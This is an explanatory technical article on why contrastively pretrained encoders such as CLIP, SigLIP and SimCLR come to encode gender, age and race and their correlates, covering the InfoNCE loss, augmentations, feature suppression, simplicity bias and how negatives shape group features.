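# Why contrastive pretraining can encode sensitive attributes and their correlates

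## What contrastive pretraining does and where sensitive attributes could enter

Contrastive pretraining trains a neural network on large collections of images, or of images with text, that nobody has labelled by hand. The network receives some items that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption, and some that do not. Training adjusts it until matching items give similar outputs and non-matching items give dissimilar ones. Researchers call the network an encoder and its output an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, that other software then uses in place of the image or text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, the best-known encoder of this kind, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text collected from the internet.

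Contrastively pretrained image encoders produce embeddings that encode the gender, age and perceived race of people in photographs, even though they are trained without explicit labels for these traits. The embeddings often also link these traits to occupations and everyday objects. This matters partly because the embeddings are widely used.

Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings directly, by embedding a query and returning the nearest images. *PinCLIP* (2026) describes live tests in Pinterest's home feed, related pins and search, and *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) covers artwork ranking and search. In *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), an e-commerce platform uses SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, to find similar-looking products. To label an image, a program similarly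 compares it with the text of each possible label. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the core abilities of SigLIP's successor.

Image generators use these encoders too. According to *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025), Stable Diffusion and many other generators rely on CLIP to connect the prompt with the picture, and *DiffCTE* (2026) describes the same use of CLIP. The generator in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) works in the embedding space of a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, whose weights no longer change.

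Assistants that accept pictures commonly use a vision encoder to turn each picture into something a language model can process. The encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*). *Firebolt-VL* (2026), a recent example, uses SigLIP as its encoder. Some models, including Gemma 4 12B, now feed patches of pixels to the language model without a pretrained encoder (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*).

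### The InfoNCE loss

To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8.

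Training proceeds in batches, groups of items that the encoder processes together before each adjustment of its weights. Take one item as the anchor. The item that belongs with it is the positive, and the two form a positive pair. The other items in the batch usually serve as negatives. The training procedure then needs a loss, a number that is small when the encoder does well. The standard choice is InfoNCE, a name that goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, give a convenient version, which for one anchor amounts to

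$$\mathcal{L}_q=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_+)/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_i)/\tau)}$$

Here $q$ is the anchor's embedding, $k_+$ is the positive's, and $k_1$ to $k_K$ are those of the $K$ negatives. The logarithm is natural, and $\tau$ (tau) is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction behaves like the probability of picking the positive out of $K+1$ candidates. As it approaches 1, the loss approaches 0. The formula is still used, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) proposes corrections to it.

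A small example shows the effect of the temperature. The anchor is one crop of a photo of a violinist, and the positive is another crop of the same photo, with a similarity of 0.7 to the anchor. The batch also contains photos of a cellist (0.6), a street (0.2) and a bowl of fruit (0.0).

At $\tau=0.5$, dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 1.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. Their exponentials are 4.06, 3.32, 1.49 and 1.00, which sum to 9.87. The positive's probability is 4.06/9.87, or 0.411, and the loss is −log 0.411 = 0.89. At $\tau=0.1$, the scaled similarities are 7, 6, 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 1,096.6, 403.4, 7.4 and 1.0. The positive's probability is 0.727 and the loss is 0.32.

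| Candidate | Similarity to the anchor | Probability at τ = 0.5 | Probability at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second crop (positive) | 0.7 | 41.1% | 72.7% |
| Cellist | 0.6 | 33.6% | 26.7% |
| Street | 0.2 | 15.1% | 0.5% |
| Bowl of fruit | 0.0 | 10.1% | 0.1% |

The embeddings are identical in both cases, so the lower loss does not mean a better encoder. The temperature changes how the correction is divided among the negatives. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient, which determines how training changes the embeddings. In it, each negative pushes the anchor away with a strength equal to its probability divided by $\tau$. When the temperature drops, that strength rises from 0.67 to 2.67 for the cellist and falls from 0.20 to less than 0.01 for the fruit. The cellist's share of the total push rises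 from 57% to 98%. The cellist is a hard negative, one that the encoder currently places close to the anchor. At a low temperature, training mostly separates the anchor from negatives like this.

### Two copies of a photo, or a photo and its caption

In image-only training, both halves of the positive pair come from a single photo. SimCLR, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, makes two altered copies of every photo in a batch of $N$ by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. That gives $2N$ copies, so each anchor has one positive and $2(N-1)$ negatives, or 16,382 negatives at the largest batch size they tried. A small network called the projection head sits between the embedding and the loss, and the researchers discard it after training.

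MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, also pairs two random views of one image but takes its negatives from a queue of embeddings from recent batches, so the number of negatives does not depend on how many images fit into memory at once. A second encoder produces the queued embeddings. Its weights are a moving average of the main encoder's, made at each step from 99.9% of the previous average and 0.1% of the main encoder's current weights. This slow change keeps older embeddings in the queue comparable with newer ones.

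Image-text training needs two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, whose embeddings share a single space. The positive pair is an image and its caption. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $i$, scaled to length 1, and $t=1/\tau$, the CLIP loss for a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

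This is InfoNCE run in both directions. In the left-hand fraction, the model picks a caption for each image, and in the right-hand one, it picks an image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so only 32,768 of the more than one billion possible pairings in a batch were real. They learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and capped $t$ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

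After pretraining, CLIP can label images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder embeds each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the label whose embedding is closest to the image's embedding.

SigLIP replaces the contest among candidates with a separate yes-or-no question for every pairing. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, set $z_{ij}$ to 1 when image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and to −1 when they do not, and minimise

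$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The extra number $b$ is a bias term in the statistical sense, unrelated to social bias. It starts at −10, with $t$ at 10, so a pair whose embeddings are at right angles begins with a match probability of about 0.00005. This is a sensible starting point because in a batch of 32,000, only one pairing in 32,000 is real. A close negative still pushes harder than a distant one, but the strength of the push depends on that pair's own score and no longer on the rest of the batch. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that for zero-shot labelling, users typically turn the SigLIP scores back into probabilities across the candidate labels, as with CLIP.

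Both image-text losses treat every other caption in the batch as unrelated to the image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "usually noisy and imperfect". Two photos of brides may have nearly the same caption, but the loss still pushes each photo away from the other's caption. A negative that shares the anchor's meaning is called a false negative. Image-only training also has false negatives whenever a batch contains two photos of the same kind of thing.

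### How an attribute could get in

A sensitive attribute is a trait such as gender, race or age on which unequal treatment is a concern. Labels in image datasets usually record what an annotator perceived and rarely how people describe themselves. A correlate, or proxy, is another feature that predicts the attribute in the data, such as clothing, hairstyle, setting or occupation. A feature can also be linked to an attribute indirectly, through another feature. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pilots. Even if the training data showed as many women as men flying planes, CLIP might still link pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

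None of the loss formulas mentions people, and none has a term that discourages the use of gender or race. Whatever helps to pick out the positive lowers the loss. A result in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* makes this exact. At the minimum of InfoNCE, the exponentiated score of a candidate is proportional to

$$\frac{p(\text{candidate}\mid\text{anchor})}{p(\text{candidate})}$$

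that is, to how much more probable the candidate is beside this anchor than in general.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the photos in a captioned dataset show a woman and half show a man, and that the word "nurse" appears in the captions of 3% of the photos of women and 1% of the photos of men, so 2% overall. For a photo with no other clue to occupation, the ratio of the probability of a "nurse" caption given the photo to its overall probability is 1.5 if the photo shows a woman and 0.5 if it shows a man. An encoder that solved its task perfectly would reproduce this threefold difference, and one that ignored gender would have a higher loss.

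Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, argue that since CLIP never observes demographic labels, any social signal must enter through the text. This is a fair account of what pushes CLIP to encode such signals, although the photo must also contain a visible cue that the text can be matched to. It doesn't cover contrastive training in general, because SimCLR and MoCo use no text, so any such signal must come from the images. Two crops of one portrait may share skin tone, hair and clothing, and those features can distinguish the pair from most of the batch. The batch's composition could also matter, since a rare group supplies few anchors and negatives.

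### Representation bias and association bias

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define two quantities, in the course of experiments on rebalancing training data, that later work on SigLIP has adopted. Representation bias concerns images that give no evidence of any group. Let $f_k(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to group label $k$ for image $x$, let $\pi_k$ be the share that the label ought to get, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over images. Then

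$$\text{representation bias}=\max_k\big|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]\big|$$

If the target is 0.5 each for "man" and "woman" and the model gives "man" an average of 0.8 on pictures of random objects, the representation bias is 0.3. The measure is based on the idea that a model without evidence should favor neither group.

Published figures use several scales. Tschannen and colleagues report a representation bias of 35.5% for one size of the original SigLIP, which they explain as a preference for "men" over "women" on more than 85.5% of random images. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports the preference rate itself, which is nearly 85% for its SigLIP models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues plot the difference between the average probabilities of the two labels, which is twice the representation bias when the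 target is an even split. Representation bias is averaged over images, so opposite associations can cancel out. A model that labelled every car "man" and every handbag "woman" would score zero if the test set held equal numbers of each.

Association bias concerns images that do show people. Let $s_k=1$ mean that the person in the image belongs to group $k$, and let $f_r(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to concept $r$, for example an occupation. Then

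$$\text{association bias}=\max_{k,r}\big|\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=0]\big|$$

Suppose a model gives "nurse" an average probability of 0.30 on photos of women and 0.10 on photos of men. If no other occupation has a wider gap, the association bias is 0.20. In their main CLIP tests, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues average the gap over all occupations instead of taking the largest, which gives smaller numbers.

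Other researchers prefer ratios. In an example from Al Sahili and colleagues, a model labels 12% of portraits of Black men and 8% of portraits of White men as criminal. The difference is only 0.04, but their measure, Max Skew, is 0.50 because Black men get the label 50% more often. For rare and damaging labels, the ratio seems more informative, provided the raw rates appear next to it.

A gap in association is also not always an error, because in photos of real scenes the women may be wearing nurses' uniforms more often than the men. That explanation is hard to defend for FairFace, a collection of cropped faces that researchers often use for such tests, because the crops leave out the scene.

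### Readable, associated, or worse served

Discussions of bias in embeddings often conflate three findings that require different evidence. An attribute is readable if a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings (a linear probe) or zero-shot labelling can recover it. It is associated with an unrelated concept if scores for that concept differ between groups, a difference measured by association bias. A group is worse served if the encoder makes more mistakes on images of or from that group, regardless of which concepts it associates with that group.

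A model can become less biased without losing its ability to recognise gender. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rebalanced CLIP's training data, both kinds of bias they measured fell, but they found no statistically significant change in how well the models told "man" from "woman" on three sets of photos. This counts against the idea that the biases fell because the models had stopped recognising gender, though it doesn't establish that nothing changed.

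SigLIP 2 evaluates both a model's biased associations and how well it works for different groups. Tschannen and colleagues reduced representation bias from 35.5% to 7.3% at one model size, but found very minor benefits or none in accuracy across household incomes and world regions. The comparison is loose because the bias figure is about gender, while the accuracy figures are about income and geography.

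Contrastive models often need to encode sensitive attributes to do their task. A model that matches captions to photos has to distinguish "mother" from "father", and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reject blindness to gender as a remedy for that reason. Similarly, a search for "my grandmother at the beach" in a photo archive requires an encoder that represents both age and gender. Encoding an attribute becomes a problem when a later program uses it for a decision that should not depend on it, and a frozen embedding comes with no warning to that program's developer that the attribute is there.

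The case for keeping an attribute such as gender readable from the embeddings is weaker for image-only encoders, which have no captions to match, and it depends on how the encoder is later used. Sorting family albums may require gender, but grading X-ray images for fractures mostly does not. Even when a use doesn't need gender, removing it alone might achieve little, because the encoder could still represent hairstyle, clothing and setting, and a classifier trained on those could predict gender.

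## What matching pairs have in common, and which shared features are learned first

To lower the InfoNCE loss, an encoder needs features that survive the alterations made to a photo and that also differ between photos. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, rewrite the loss in a form that separates these two requirements. For one anchor, their version amounts to

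$$\tau\mathcal{L}_q=-\mathrm{sim}(q,k_+)+\tau\log\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k)/\tau)$$

where the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The first term rewards similar embeddings for two views of one photo, and the second rewards distance from other photos. In a collection of portraits, the presence of a face survives most alterations but does nothing to tell the photos apart. Perceived gender usually survives too, and it divides the collection.

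An example with invented numbers shows how much such a feature can lower the loss. If an anchor has 1,024 candidates and half of them share its perceived gender, an encoder that represents only gender can rule out the other half. At best, this lowers the loss from log 1,024 = 6.93 to log 512 = 6.24. If hair colour had four equally common values and were independent of gender, representing it too could lower the loss by another 1.39. But if hair length matched gender in every photo, representing either one would lower the loss by the same amount, and adding the other would not lower it further. The same is true of any attribute and a perfect correlate of it.

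### What the standard alterations leave intact

SimCLR, the image-only method of Chen and colleagues, makes each view by cropping a random 8% to 100% of the photo's area, resizing the crop, flipping it left to right half the time, distorting its colours and blurring it half the time. In the SimCLR-style code of *RUSH* (2022), each view has an 80% chance of having its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue changed, and a 20% chance of being converted to greyscale. With those settings, both views keep their original colours in about 2.6% of pairs.

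The table shows which cues each alteration should leave intact, based on reasoning about what the operations do to an image rather than on measurements.

| Alteration | Cues it disturbs | Cues it mostly leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Anything outside the frame, which may be the face, the clothing or the background | Skin tone, hair, signs of age and gender, and clothing, wherever both crops show them |
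| Colour change | Skin tone, hair colour, colour of clothes and background | Face shape, hair length, beards, wrinkles, cut of clothes, objects in the background |
| Blur | Wrinkles, stubble, fabric texture | Skin tone, hair colour and length, outline of clothes, general look of the background |
| Flip | Side of a hair parting, lettering | Nearly everything else, including gender, skin tone and age |

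Colour change is the only one of these augmentations that directly disturbs skin tone, and it does so incompletely. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) models a brightness change as multiplying all the pixels in a colour channel by the same number, which would leave the ratio of a person's skin brightness to their hair brightness unchanged. Colour changes also leave face shape and hair texture intact, and these predict perceived race too.

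Cropping can also produce a pair in which one view shows a face and the other only a jacket. To match them, the encoder has to use whatever the jacket reveals about its wearer, which could include gender. The loss can therefore reward the encoder for learning that an attribute and its correlates go together, even when no single cue is visible in both views. This is an inference from the loss, and it applies to a minority of pairs. With crop sizes drawn as in SimCLR, roughly 58% of pairs must overlap because their combined area is larger than the photo.

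Researchers chose these alterations because they help with recognising objects, not to hide gender or age. Two crops of one photo tend to have similar colours, and Chen, Luo and Li note that this similarity suppresses the learning of object classes unless the colours are distorted. Colour distortion isn't enough by itself. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* cites SimCLR results in which a linear probe reached 18.8% accuracy with colour distortion alone and 56.3% with cropping added.

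Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, measured what such alterations preserve. They used datasets in which the class of interest correlates with a second, "spurious" attribute, such as the background behind a bird. For each pair of subgroups, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and then tested it on altered images. The classifier's error rate estimates how often the alterations make an image from one subgroup look like an image from the other.

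On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, the error was 10.4% for subgroups that differed only in class and 3.7% for subgroups that differed only in the spurious attribute. If the class is blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, as is usual for this benchmark, the alterations disguised hair colour almost three times as often as gender. That is plausible because they strongly distort colour. The measure is imperfect, since a class that is hard to recognise in unaltered photos would also produce a high error rate. But the error was higher for the class than for the spurious attribute in all four datasets tested, including 25.3% for birds and 11.2% for their backgrounds.

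The same researchers worked out the consequence for a simplified contrastive loss and four subgroups of equal size. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that alterations link two images that share only the attribute, $\beta$ the chance for images that share only the class, $\gamma$ for images that share neither and $\rho$ for images that share both. The parts of the embedding devoted to the attribute and to the class then have maximum sizes of

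$$B_{\text{attribute}}=\sqrt{\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma},\qquad B_{\text{class}}=\sqrt{\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma}$$

When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, as in their measurements, the attribute takes up more of the embedding than the class does. This argument does not require unequal group sizes.

### Shared information, wanted or not

There is a more general way to state what the loss rewards. Mutual information, written $I(v_1;v_2)$, measures how much seeing one view reduces uncertainty about the other. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, use a known result linking it to the InfoNCE loss. With $M$ candidates,

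$$\mathcal{L}\ \geq\ \log M-I(v_1;v_2)$$

The more information the two views share, the lower the loss can go. A balanced two-valued feature that is always the same in both views contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the mutual information, which matches the gender example above. If the alterations reversed the feature in a tenth of pairs, it would contribute 0.37. Skin tone, posture and wallpaper all add to this mutual information, whether or not anyone wants the model to encode them.

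Tian and colleagues argue that the best views share only what the eventual task needs. Writing $x$ for the original image and $y$ for the task's label, they would choose the views that minimise $I(v_1;v_2)$ subject to

$$I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

so that each view keeps everything about the label and the two have as little else in common as possible. The difficulty is that pretraining usually has no $y$, because a general-purpose encoder has to serve many tasks.

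Experiments by Tian and colleagues support the idea that there is a best amount of information for two views to share. They took pairs of 64-pixel patches from high-resolution photos and increased the offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on object recognition rose until the offset reached 128 pixels and then fell. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) reports a similar curve, with poorer embeddings when the views shared too much or too little. Neither result concerns bias, and the best amount of shared information for recognising objects could still include plenty about gender. Tian and colleagues warn that their ways of making views "are not bias free, even when they do not use labels".

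Another of their experiments shows that an encoder doesn't always learn a feature that the two views share. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photo, and controlled which of three features the views shared: the digit, its position and the background. A linear probe misclassified 16.8% of digits when the views shared only the digit, but 88.8% when they shared all three features, which is close to the 90% expected from random guessing. The error rate for classifying the background rose only from 51.7% when it was the only shared feature to 56.3% when all three were shared.

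### When an easy feature displaces a harder one

Feature suppression occurs when an encoder fails to learn a useful feature because an easier one already lowers the loss. Chen, Luo and Li studied it by adding easy features to ordinary images in controlled amounts.

In one experiment, researchers pasted a handwritten digit, repeated at nine fixed positions, onto each photo from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photos. SimCLR made its two views from the combined image, so both views contained the digit and the object. As the training set included more distinct digit images, linear probes got better at identifying the digit and much worse at recognising the object. Object recognition barely declined in a network trained with object labels on the same images.

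An object's size can have the same effect. The researchers placed two digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels, kept one at 20 by 20 and enlarged the other. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the small digit. An untrained network scores about 17%.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
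| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit fell from almost perfect to very low when the other digit was much larger, while its accuracy on the large digit stayed above 98%. A lower temperature delayed this drop but didn't prevent it. Crowding alone doesn't explain the drop, because SimCLR performed well with eight digits of equal size on one canvas.

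The most extreme test gave each image extra channels, alongside red, green and blue, that held a random number. The alterations didn't change these channels, so the number was the same in both views. On CIFAR-10, a set of small object photos, adding fewer than 15 random bits made the embeddings as poor as if the encoder had ignored the picture. Changing the batch size or the form of the contrastive loss didn't help, and neither did using MoCo's queue of stored embeddings.

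Fifteen bits are enough because they give 32,768 possible numbers. In a batch of 1,024 photos, an anchor would share its number with another photo only about 3% of the time, so an encoder that reads the number can nearly always find the positive. It then has almost no incentive to learn from the picture itself. Larger batches restore some of that incentive, but the batch must double to offset each additional bit. The researchers estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion.

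Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. For example, camera images don't come with an added channel of random numbers. The experiments show that suppression can happen and that its strength depends on the competing feature, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary photos.

### Shortcut solutions and simplicity bias

Suppression can occur even when training reaches the lowest possible loss. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, assuming that images are made from several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and that the number of negatives is unlimited. For any chosen feature, one encoder then reaches the lowest loss while discarding that feature completely, and another reaches the same loss while separating all its values. This is possible because a single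 well-spread feature can already give both views the same embedding and distribute different images evenly over the sphere, which is all the loss requires.

They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. The encoders with lower loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse. An encoder with a lower contrastive loss can therefore be worse for tasks that depend on shape or texture.

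Training settings affected which features the encoder learned. A high temperature favoured colour, while a low one favoured shape and texture and weakened colour. Harder negatives also shifted learning away from colour, since colour can't separate an anchor from a negative of the same colour. This trade-off is avoidable, though. Altering the embeddings during training to weaken the features the encoder was already using improved probe results for all three features at once.

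Even if an encoder suppresses gender, correlates such as hair length and clothing could still reveal it in real photos. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that features are independent, in which case suppressing gender would leave no trace of it.

If the loss permits both kinds of encoder, something else must determine which one training produces. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) propose simplicity bias as the explanation. This is the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions before complex ones. Their theorems are about a linear model, which multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant. The theorems assume a variant of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse, and a dataset with equal numbers of every combination of features. In their example, each image has a class (dog or cat),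 a subclass (fluffy or not) and one of several irrelevant features, such as a background of grass or forest. Altering an image redraws its noise but keeps these features.

Many settings of the weights reach the lowest possible loss. Xue and colleagues take the one with the smallest weights overall, known as the minimum-norm solution, as the simplest. Let $\phi_1$ be the strength of the class feature, $\phi_2$ that of the subclass feature and $\phi_3$ to $\phi_K$ those of the irrelevant ones. For an embedding with $p$ dimensions, where $p$ is at most $K$, they compare

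$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\quad\ldots,\quad\frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

The entries after the initial 1 measure how strongly the images vary along each feature. If $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest entries, then with high probability the simplest solution contains no information about the class, even though other solutions with equally low loss do contain it.

For example, let $K=4$, with strengths of 0.8 for the class, 0.7 for the subclass and 1.2 for each of two irrelevant features. The entries are then 1, 0.64 for the class, 0.49 for the subclass and 0.72 for each irrelevant feature. A three-dimensional embedding keeps only the three largest entries, which are the 1 and the two for the irrelevant features, so it loses the class. A four-dimensional embedding also keeps the class.

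This predicts that larger embeddings will help, and they did in experiments with real networks. On CIFAR-10 images with two random bits added, widening the network, and with it the embedding, raised accuracy on the finer categories from 34.4% to 76.7%.

Another theorem describes suppression that persists however large the embedding is. It applies when the irrelevant features vary so much that almost every image has its own, and the alterations disturb the class but preserve the irrelevant feature. If gender counts as the irrelevant feature, the CelebA measurements of Hamidieh and colleagues fit the second condition but not the first, because the dataset has only two gender labels. A person's individual face or the exact background comes much closer to being unique to each image.

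Xue and colleagues also explain class collapse, in which the subclasses of a class end up with indistinguishable embeddings. They study it in supervised contrastive learning, where the loss pulls together all images with the same class label. Again, some solutions with the lowest loss keep the subclasses apart, but the minimum-norm solution does not. When the researchers trained a network on 20 broad categories of photos, accuracy on the 100 finer categories within them rose for about 200 passes through the data, then fell as the network lost distinctions it had learned. CLIP and SimCLR don't use class labels of this kind, so the theorem doesn't show that they would merge groups of people.

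The link between simplicity bias and actual training is still partly conjecture. Xue and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on whether gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours the minimum-norm solution in problems like this one. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) nevertheless applies the idea to a system that learns to locate sounds in video. When two things make noise at once, the one whose sound and image already match better at the start of training comes to dominate, and the system neglects the other.

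A network's preference for simple features may also weaken as the dataset grows. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression. A complex feature takes longer to describe, so it is worth learning only if it makes enough examples easier to describe. More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature. In other conditions, more data lets the network learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable. The experiments covered only supervised learning.

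### Are demographic cues easy to learn?

None of the experiments described so far shows how early a contrastive encoder learns gender, skin tone and age relative to other features. The best evidence on faces comes from supervised learning. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets from UTKFace, a collection of over 33,000 labelled faces, so that ethnicity, gender and age predicted the correct answer equally well. For instance, all the faces with one answer might be young women of one ethnicity, and all those with the other answer might be older men of another. They then tested the networks on faces that broke the pattern to see which cue the networks had used. Three different kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and the order held across ten runs with different starting weights.

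Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to the simplicity of the features. They checked this on drawings of simple shapes, where a network needed about 1,200 parameters to memorise colour labels and 17,600 to memorise shape labels. They did not report the same measurement for faces, but suggest that ethnicity was learned first because skin colour is an easy cue. If so, the order may not carry over to SimCLR, which distorts colour in nearly every pair. Blur would do little to remove skin tone. It preserves low-frequency features, meaning gradual changes across an image, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that simpler models favour these features.

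*Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tracked how quickly SimCLR, a contrastive method, brought together the two views of each image. It used a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of images had a type of visual corruption that matched their class. SimCLR learned those images faster than the exceptions. By analogy, in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men have blond hair, SimCLR should learn blond men more slowly. But image corruption is a very different cue from gender, and the slower learning could also be due to the rarity of the exceptions.

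Hamidieh and colleagues tested encoders trained on CelebA by training a linear probe on balanced data, so that the probe itself had no correlation to exploit. Accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup was below average for both SimCLR (76.7%) and SimSiam (77.5%), a related method without negatives. This is direct evidence that embeddings from photos of people can work less well for one subgroup. It doesn't show that the encoder learned gender first, since some subgroups may be harder to classify.

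Changing what the views share is a more convincing test of the mechanism, but the recent example concerns birds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) generated versions of each bird photo with different backgrounds and used them as positive pairs, so the background no longer helped to match them. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was 92.5% with this pretraining and 89.6% when the network trained on the same generated images with labels only. An equivalent experiment for gender would need pairs that show the same person with a different apparent gender, and deciding what else should stay the same would be much harder than it is when changing the background of a bird photo.

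The claim that demographic cues are easy features for contrastive encoders therefore rests largely on analogy. The strongest version, in which gender and race crowd out all other features as the 15 random bits did, is also doubtful because gender and race are too coarse. UTKFace has two gender labels and five ethnicity labels, which make ten combinations and carry at most 3.3 bits. An encoder that represented only these labels would still face about 100 indistinguishable candidates in a batch of 1,024, so learning other features would further reduce its loss.

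Suppression may even make demographic cues harder to learn. A face may occupy a tiny part of a street scene, and the experiments with large and small digits suggest that an encoder could learn the features of buildings and cars instead. In a cropped portrait, the face is the dominant object, so other features are less likely to suppress its features. An encoder trained on street scenes could still pick up gender indirectly if larger, easier features, such as the setting or the clothes, differ between the men and women in its training photos.

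## How the choice of negatives rewards group features

A feature that both views of a photo share lowers the loss only if it also sets the photo apart from the negatives. How much a feature such as gender helps therefore depends on who else is in the batch. Most contrastive training draws its batches at random, so a group that makes up 95% of the photos supplies about 95% of the negatives.

### How strongly each negative pushes

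Write $s_+$ for the similarity between the anchor and its positive, and $s_i$ for its similarity to negative $i$. The InfoNCE loss for this anchor, split into two terms as before, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{s_+}{\tau}+\log\Big(e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}\Big)$$

Differentiating with respect to each similarity gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=\frac{P_i}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i P_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

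$P_i$ is the softmax weight of negative $i$, the probability that the encoder would mistake it for the positive. Each negative's push is proportional to this weight. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, point out that the pull towards the positive equals the sum of these pushes, so each negative contributes a share of a common total.

The same formula shows how much of the push comes from each group of people. Let $p$ be the share of negatives that belong to the anchor's own group, and let $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ be the average values of $e^{s_i/\tau}$ for negatives inside and outside that group. Then

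$$\text{own group's share of the push}=\frac{p\,E_{\text{in}}}{p\,E_{\text{in}}+(1-p)\,E_{\text{out}}}$$

Before the encoder has learned to tell the groups apart, the two averages are about equal, and this share is $p$. In a dataset split 5% to 95%, a minority anchor gets 95% of its push from the majority group, so almost any feature that differs between the groups will remove most of that push. A majority anchor gets only 5% of its push from the minority, so the same feature removes little of its push.

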